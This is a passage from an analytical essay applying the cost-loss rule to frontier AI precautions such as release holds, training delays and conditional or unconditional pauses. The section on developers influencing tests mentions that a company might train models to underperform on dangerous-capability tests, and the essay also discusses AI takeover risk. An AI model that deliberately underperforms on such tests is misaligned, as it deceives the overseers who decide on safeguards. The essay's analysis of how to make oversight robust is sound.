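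Amodei disclosed other steps in the same essay, and some reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six-week delay to a model's public release, but Amodei applied it to pretraining. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the pause in general releases separately. That pause has no fixed length and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse filters, which the company had found fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

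An evaluation of safeguards therefore led to the release pause, much as one had in June, but this time the developer found the weakness and acted on it voluntarily.

We can infer even less about Anthropic's cost-loss ratio from the training delay than from the other decisions, because both p and e are unknown. If the delay cost $0.5 billion and the possible loss was $10 billion, as in the worked example, p times e would have to exceed 5 percent to justify the delay. If the next model had a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, six weeks of extra work would have to remove more than a fifth of the loss. If the chance were 10 percent, the work would have to remove more than half.

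Some readers of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay might be for show. One pointed out that it would end around when the new Congress took office. Others replied that a fake pause would lose the company trust for very little gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Both arguments are guesses about motive. Evidence of how Anthropic used its staff and computers during those weeks would be more informative.

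Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Unless the company defines what would satisfy it, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it resumed because the danger had fallen or because waiting had become too expensive.

### Judging a precaution afterwards

The outcome of one of these decisions is weak evidence of whether it was right, although people naturally judge by it. Suppose the developer in the worked example puts the probability of danger at 10 percent, releases the model anyway, and no disaster follows. A harmless model would never cause a disaster and a dangerous one would cause one only 1 percent of the time, so the probability that the model was dangerous falls only from 10 to 9.9 percent. The release will look like good judgement even though it was a mistake by the developer's own standard.

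If the developer holds back the model and the safeguards work perfectly, there will be no disaster whether or not the model is dangerous. The absence of a disaster then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is not evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, though critics may cite it that way, or that the precaution worked.

A disaster would be much stronger evidence that the model was dangerous, but it would not prove the estimate wrong, because dangers given a 10 percent probability should turn out to be real one time in ten.

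Capability is easier to check than harm because a developer can keep a copy of a model and test it again years later. Such a test can show whether the original alarm was correct even if nobody ever misused the model. Evaluators should run it twice, once with the tools that existed when the decision was made and once with the best new ones. Otherwise they might blame the original team for missing a capability that nobody could have detected at the time.

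Even a perfect retest of one model cannot show whether the probability assigned to it was right, so checking the estimates takes a series of models. Suppose a developer estimates a 10 percent chance that each model is dangerous, when the true figure is 30 percent. There is a 24 percent chance that none of the first four models proves dangerous, so the error could easily go unnoticed. After 20 models, the chance of seeing three or fewer dangerous ones would be 11 percent, compared with 87 percent if the developer's estimate were accurate.

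No company makes 20 such decisions quickly. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, or by also forecasting smaller outcomes they can check within weeks, such as whether a model will pass a particular test or outside testers will get around a filter.

For a fair check, a developer would need to record:

- its probability that the capability is present, with the date and the reasons, before it decides
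- its estimates of the precaution's cost, the possible loss, and the share of the loss the precaution would remove
- every test result, including failed runs, and how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities
- the alternatives it rejected
- a preserved copy of the model and its safeguards
- the results of retests on dates fixed in advance, whatever they show

Different records would help most with each of the four decisions.

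| Decision | Most useful record |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | The later tests that Anthropic promised, and whether they placed the model above or below the threshold |
| Restrictions on Astra | OpenAI's probability on 6 August, and the internal report on which it based its view of the safeguards |
| Export-control order | The evidence the government had on 12 June, and what it asked Anthropic to do beforehand |
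| November training delay | The standard that Anthropic's security and alignment work has to meet before training starts |

Some of this material would help attackers, which is OpenAI's reason for publishing only a summary of its safeguards report. A developer could give the records to an outside body that keeps the details secret but publishes how well the probabilities matched the retests. Anthropic already gives METR and other outside evaluators access to its models similar to what its employees have, so these evaluators could also hold the forecasts. They would need to receive the forecasts before the decision, and the company must not be able to edit them afterwards.

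## Where the rule breaks down or is disputed

The cost-loss rule works best when people know the probability of danger, can put a finite figure on the loss, and trust the test. A frontier AI developer may meet none of these conditions. Some people conclude that the rule cannot settle decisions about AI, while others conclude that a precaution should not depend on a test at all.

### When nobody knows the probability

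*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, American aviation guidance limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

They consider a risk threshold the better trigger in principle, because it targets the harm itself and a company can apply the same limit to hacking and to biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also keeps the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But they do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risks well enough to base release decisions on the estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them.

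Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company start by choosing the risk it will accept, then model how a capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it. A high risk estimate can still affect a particular release, for instance by requiring the company to notify its board or run more tests, but it should not be the only basis for the decision.

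This advice is reasonable, but it still requires the uncertain estimates. Whoever sets the capability threshold has to estimate how likely a model with that capability is to lead to disaster, and evaluators have to judge how likely the model is to have the capability.

Two years later, the risk estimates had improved less than the proposals for using them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that risk modelling for frontier AI was still at an early stage and warned that numerical scores can seem more precise than they are. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes much the same approach as Koessler and colleagues, deriving capability thresholds from expected harm. It arrives at a minimum threshold for hacking but lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of a biological attack.

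AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and proposes using risk estimates directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company creates over a coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average. The group, which forecasts AI progress, thinks this would be the best system if regulators ran it well. It would start with simpler measures, though, because risk limits need more preparation and are easier to get wrong.

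### Choosing with a range instead of a number

Evaluators who cannot defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Suppose the evaluators in the worked example can say only that the probability of danger is between 0 and 8 percent. Holding the model costs $0.5 billion, and releasing it has an expected loss of between zero and $0.8 billion, so the decision depends on how the developer treats the range.

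| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the midpoint | At 4 percent, release has an expected loss of $0.4 billion, less than the hold | Release |
| Assume the worst case | At 8 percent, release has an expected loss of $0.8 billion, more than the hold | Hold |
| Minimise the largest regret | Releasing could turn out $0.3 billion worse than holding, but holding could turn out $0.5 billion worse than releasing | Release |

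*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) explains that the worst-case rule treats the decision as a game against an opponent who picks the most damaging probability in the range. The rule's weakness is that only the top of the range affects the decision, so a developer would hold back the model whether the range was 0 to 8 percent or 7 to 8 percent.

Regret here is measured against the best choice for someone who knew the true probability. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, work through the same problem for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating a disease the patient may not have. If the treatment fully neutralises the disease, a doctor who wants to minimise the largest regret should treat when the midpoint of the range is above the ordinary threshold. With two options,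 then, the regret rule and the midpoint rule always agree.

All three rules would lead to a hold if the range were 0 to 12 percent, because its midpoint is 6 percent. Complete ignorance is a poor argument for release. A developer that knew nothing would have a range of 0 to 100 percent and a midpoint of 50 percent, so it should hold whenever the hold costs less than half the loss.

Dominitz and Manski also let the decision-maker give some possibilities more weight than others. Suppose the range comes from two evaluators, one who estimates 0 percent and one who estimates 8 percent, and the developer gives the lower estimate half as much weight. The largest weighted regret from holding then falls from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. This is less than the $0.3 billion from releasing, so the developer should hold.

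*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that adding an option can reverse the regret rule's ranking of the others, even if nobody would choose the new one. A developer could exploit this flaw by adding options until the one it wanted ranked first.

Many statisticians would instead average over the uncertainty. Katz and Ehrendorfer (2004), in *Bayesian approach to decision making using ensemble weather forecasts*, criticise treating the share of forecast runs that predict an event as its exact probability. Suppose none of ten runs predicts frost. That habit gives a probability of zero, but if every frequency of frost was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, so an orchard with a cost-loss ratio of 5 percent should protect its trees. By the same arithmetic, if ten AI models in a row have been harmless, the base rate for the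 eleventh is still above zero.

If the developer considers every value from 0 to 8 percent equally plausible, the average is 4 percent and it should release the model. The range still matters because it determines the value of better information. The true figure has a three-in-eight chance of being above 5 percent, and in that case releasing would cost an average of $150 million more than holding. The developer should therefore pay up to about $56 million to learn the true figure before deciding.

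Averaging is the best approach for a developer that has any view about which parts of the range are more plausible, but it depends on honest estimates. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) shows that a threshold that is right for accurate predictions can be wrong for predictions from a flawed model. If evaluators' estimates were usually half the true probability, the developer should either act at an estimate of 2.5 percent or double the estimates and keep the 5 percent threshold.

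Accounting for uncertainty about the probability can also help with secondary goals. In *Ambiguity in ensemble forecasting*, Allen (2009) tested this in a simplified model of the atmosphere. Reversing selected decisions to protect greatly reduced repeated false alarms without reducing the main value of the forecasts. A developer worried about its credibility might similarly reverse some decisions to take precautions in close cases.

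### When the loss has no upper limit

The threshold C/L falls towards zero as the possible loss grows. The table uses the same $0.5 billion hold, 10 percent base rate and 20 percent false alarm rate as the worked example.

| Expected loss if the capability is present | Threshold | Hit rate needed before an all-clear justifies release |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | 62% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 96.4% |
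| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 99.64% |
| $10 trillion | 0.005% | 99.964% |

If the loss were infinite, the developer could release a model only after a perfect test. Every real test leaves some chance of danger, so the developer would hold every model whatever the result, and the evaluation would be useless.

Supporters of precaution can accept that people usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents. But as AI Futures Project points out, that approach fails when "a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious and harder to reverse.

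A related argument concerns dangers nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski discuss a version by Grant and Quiggin, who compare a well-understood option with one that may bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that covers only known risks makes the second option look better than it is.

Dominitz and Manski show how to include such surprises without treating them as infinitely bad. The decision-maker gives the unknown possibilities a weight and sets bounds on how much worse the risky option could be if one of them occurred. At a 4 percent probability of danger, releasing the model beats holding it by $0.1 billion. If an unknown problem would make releasing at least $2 billion worse, a weight of 0.05, compared with a total of 1 for the known possibilities, is enough to reverse the decision. People can then dispute the precautionary argument in detail by asking where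 the weight and the $2 billion came from.

Taken literally, the argument from an infinite loss would forbid releasing a model with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being dangerous, along with many ordinary activities. And if holding a model back has any chance of causing the same infinite loss, perhaps because a careless rival develops a similar model first, then both choices have an infinite expected loss and the rule cannot rank them.

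One response is to treat the loss as finite. At the illustrative $10 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people alive today would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a dangerous model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing them, L would be $80 billion and the threshold would be about 0.6 percent, which is strict but which a very good test could meet. People who also count future generations would get a far larger loss, so this response doesn't resolve the problem for them.

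Another approach is to compare how likely the catastrophe is under each choice. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a 2024 forum post, argues that debates about pausing AI development focus too much on whether the risk of ruin is high and too little on whether a pause would reduce it. It argues that a five-year pause would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk from 5 to 4 percent, even though some people would die preventable deaths in the meantime.

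Those deaths can be included in the calculation. If ruin means that everyone dies, a one-point reduction in risk saves 80 million lives on average, or 16 million for each year of the pause. Counting only people alive today, the pause is worthwhile unless faster AI progress would have prevented more than 16 million deaths a year, over a quarter of the roughly 60 million that occur. This threshold depends on the assumed one-point reduction. If the pause cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, the threshold would fall to 1.6 million deaths a year.

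Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. The usual reply, which appears in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, is that slower development would mostly postpone these benefits. That is true for humanity as a whole, but some people would die before the postponed cures arrived.

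Delaying medical benefits can also change the decision about a single model. If releasing the model in the worked example would save ten lives a week, a six-week hold would result in 60 more deaths. Valuing each life at $10 million adds $0.6 billion to the cost of the hold and raises the threshold from 5 to 11 percent. A developer that counts deaths from misuse in L but leaves deaths from delay out of C is biased towards holding.

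### One decision or many

The cost-loss rule minimises average expense, which is a natural goal for a farmer who faces frost every spring. A developer that releases a model at the 5 percent threshold will see either no disaster or one that costs $1 trillion, so it will never experience the average. Critics can reasonably ask why the average should matter for a decision the developer makes only once.

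The usual argument for minimising expected loss in a one-off decision is that society takes many different risks, from dams to new medicines, and will probably lose less in total if it minimises the expected loss from each. This argument works for losses that society can recover from, but not for extinction, because there would be no later decisions to average over.

Small risks also add up over repeated releases. At the threshold in the worked example, each release has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in disaster. After 100 such releases, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5 percent, and after 1,000 it is 39 percent. If nobody could recover from the disaster, limiting the risk of each release is not enough, and there should also be a limit on the total risk.

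A risk limit that looks reckless compared with aviation may still be an improvement over developing AI at full speed. AI Futures Project's proposal gives an example limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, where existential risk means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. If three companies each ran that risk, the total after a year would be about 30 percent. The group calls the limit "enormously high" but thinks development at full speed could be much worse, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover in its example.

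People may also want to avoid one large disaster more than many small ones with the same total harm. The Dutch nuclear industry has explicit limits that reflect this preference. Koessler and colleagues report that the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the limit by a factor of 100, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would lower it only by a factor of 10.

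The right amount of risk aversion depends on how large the loss is compared with what people have. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds equally to well-being. On that assumption, a disaster that destroyed 1 percent of the world's income would be hardly any worse than its dollar cost suggests. The $1 trillion disaster in the worked example is roughly that size, so risk aversion barely changes the threshold. A disaster that destroyed 90 percent of the world's income would be about two and a half times as bad as its dollar cost suggests, so the threshold should be divided by about two and a half.

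A developer has to apply this adjustment to the loss or to the threshold, not both. It should also keep risk aversion out of its probability estimate. Raising p "to be on the safe side" makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and nobody can check the estimate afterwards.

### When developers can influence the test

Unlike a storm, a developer can change its behaviour to avoid triggering a warning. It can choose easier tasks, test an early version of the model, put less effort into bringing out the model's abilities, or interpret a borderline result in its own favour. AI Futures Project warns that a company might even train its models to do badly on dangerous capability tests.

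Koessler and colleagues see the same danger in risk estimates. If a high estimate stops a release, a company has a reason to produce a low one, and the process is subjective enough to make that easy. The incentive is weaker with a capability threshold, though still present, because the connection between the estimate and the decision is less obvious.

An all-clear is less informative when developers are suspected of suppressing alarms. If they suppressed half of all alarms, an all-clear would leave a 6.9 percent chance of danger, the same as with weak elicitation. A regulator with a 5 percent threshold could no longer accept an all-clear from anyone, including honest developers. Honest companies therefore have a reason to invite outside evaluators.

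Penalties can help, but they have to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose an auditor discovers the manipulation with probability d, and a company that is caught has to pay a fine and still carry out the hold. Cheating then saves the company the cost of the hold, C, with probability 1 − d and costs it the fine with probability d. A company that cares only about money will be honest if the fine is greater than C(1 − d)/d.

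| Chance of detection | Fine needed for a $0.5 billion hold | Fine needed for a $5 billion pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 80% | $0.125 billion | $1.25 billion |

A more expensive precaution requires a proportionally larger fine, so a trigger for a long pause needs much better enforcement than one for extra filters. Better detection is more effective than bigger fines, since quadrupling the chance of detection from 20 to 80 percent cuts the necessary fine by a factor of 16. California's $1 million fine would deter this company from dodging a $0.5 billion hold only if the chance of detection were at least 99.8 percent.

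Lawsuits could add to the deterrent. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough by itself. Lawsuits also come only after the harm, so they are little use against an irreversible disaster.

Outside evaluators mainly improve detection. Amodei's September essay proposes giving them permanent, employee-like access so they can check how a company trains its models as well as how it tests the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator present throughout training and testing can notice a test the company ran but never reported, or a version of the model it chose not to test.

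A voluntary arrangement still leaves the company in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race he wants to slow. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei also wants mandatory third-party tests before the most powerful models are released, with government authority to block or withdraw a model that fails.

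Assessors can come under pressure too. AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby them and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of a weapon, so that one dishonest assessor has less influence. This does not protect against a bias that all the assessors share. If all five assessors in a five-stage estimate lowered their figures by 13 percent, the final probability would be halved.

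Governments may misuse the power to judge risk, as some people suspected after the export-control order against Anthropic. AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power would apply to all frontier companies equally, while subjective risk assessments make it easier for a hostile government to punish one of them. Publishing the assessors' reasons would make such abuse easier to spot.

### Pausing without waiting for a test

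If tests are uncertain and easy to influence, a developer or government could take the precaution without testing first. The cost-loss rule supports this whenever the base rate is above the threshold and no available test could bring the probability below it.

In the worked example, a developer that uses the imagined test faces a cost of $0.33 billion per model, compared with $0.50 billion if it holds every model. But that comparison assumes no harm occurs before the test result arrives. If more than about 21 percent of the loss occurs earlier, during training or internal use, and a pause before training costs the same as the hold and prevents the whole loss, pausing every time becomes cheaper than testing.

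An unconditional pause doesn't require anyone to agree on a test, and no developer can avoid the pause by passing one. AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as its first option because governments could introduce it with little preparation, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and thinks governments could skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far away.

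A pause is worthwhile only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn almost nothing from the models of the day about controlling more powerful ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, since current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. But he rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first. AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the technology they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

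Calling for a pause too early might also make a later one harder. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined campaigns against several models in a row, each followed by a harmless release, until pausing became "a laughing stock". The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Three years after the 2023 proposals, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development.

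Supporters of conditional pauses want companies to stop only when a test reveals a dangerous capability. Researchers would then spend the pause studying more powerful models, and people who doubt the danger could support the rule because it costs nothing unless the danger appears. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of such a scheme:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
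- Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The shared auditor does the most to stop rivals from profiting when one company pauses. But the auditor would face intense pressure over each test, because a single failure would stop every company. Whichever version governments or companies choose, they need to agree on it before a test reveals a dangerous capability, because negotiating afterwards could take too long.

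Conditional pauses are easier to justify when evaluators can detect the danger early and the precaution can start quickly. An unconditional pause makes more sense when a model could do serious harm during training, or when too much risk would remain even if a test found no danger. A government could use both for different dangers. For example, it could require a test before the release of a model that might help attackers, and a fixed delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

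Anthropic has adopted such a delay. Parekh reports that the company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. AI Futures Project suggests waiting perhaps nine months after a model finishes training. Such a delay applies whether or not a test has raised an alarm, so a company gains nothing by manipulating the result. It also gives evaluators time to test the model before its successor depends on it. Fourteen days would be just long enough for the two-week test in the worked example, with no time to repeat it.
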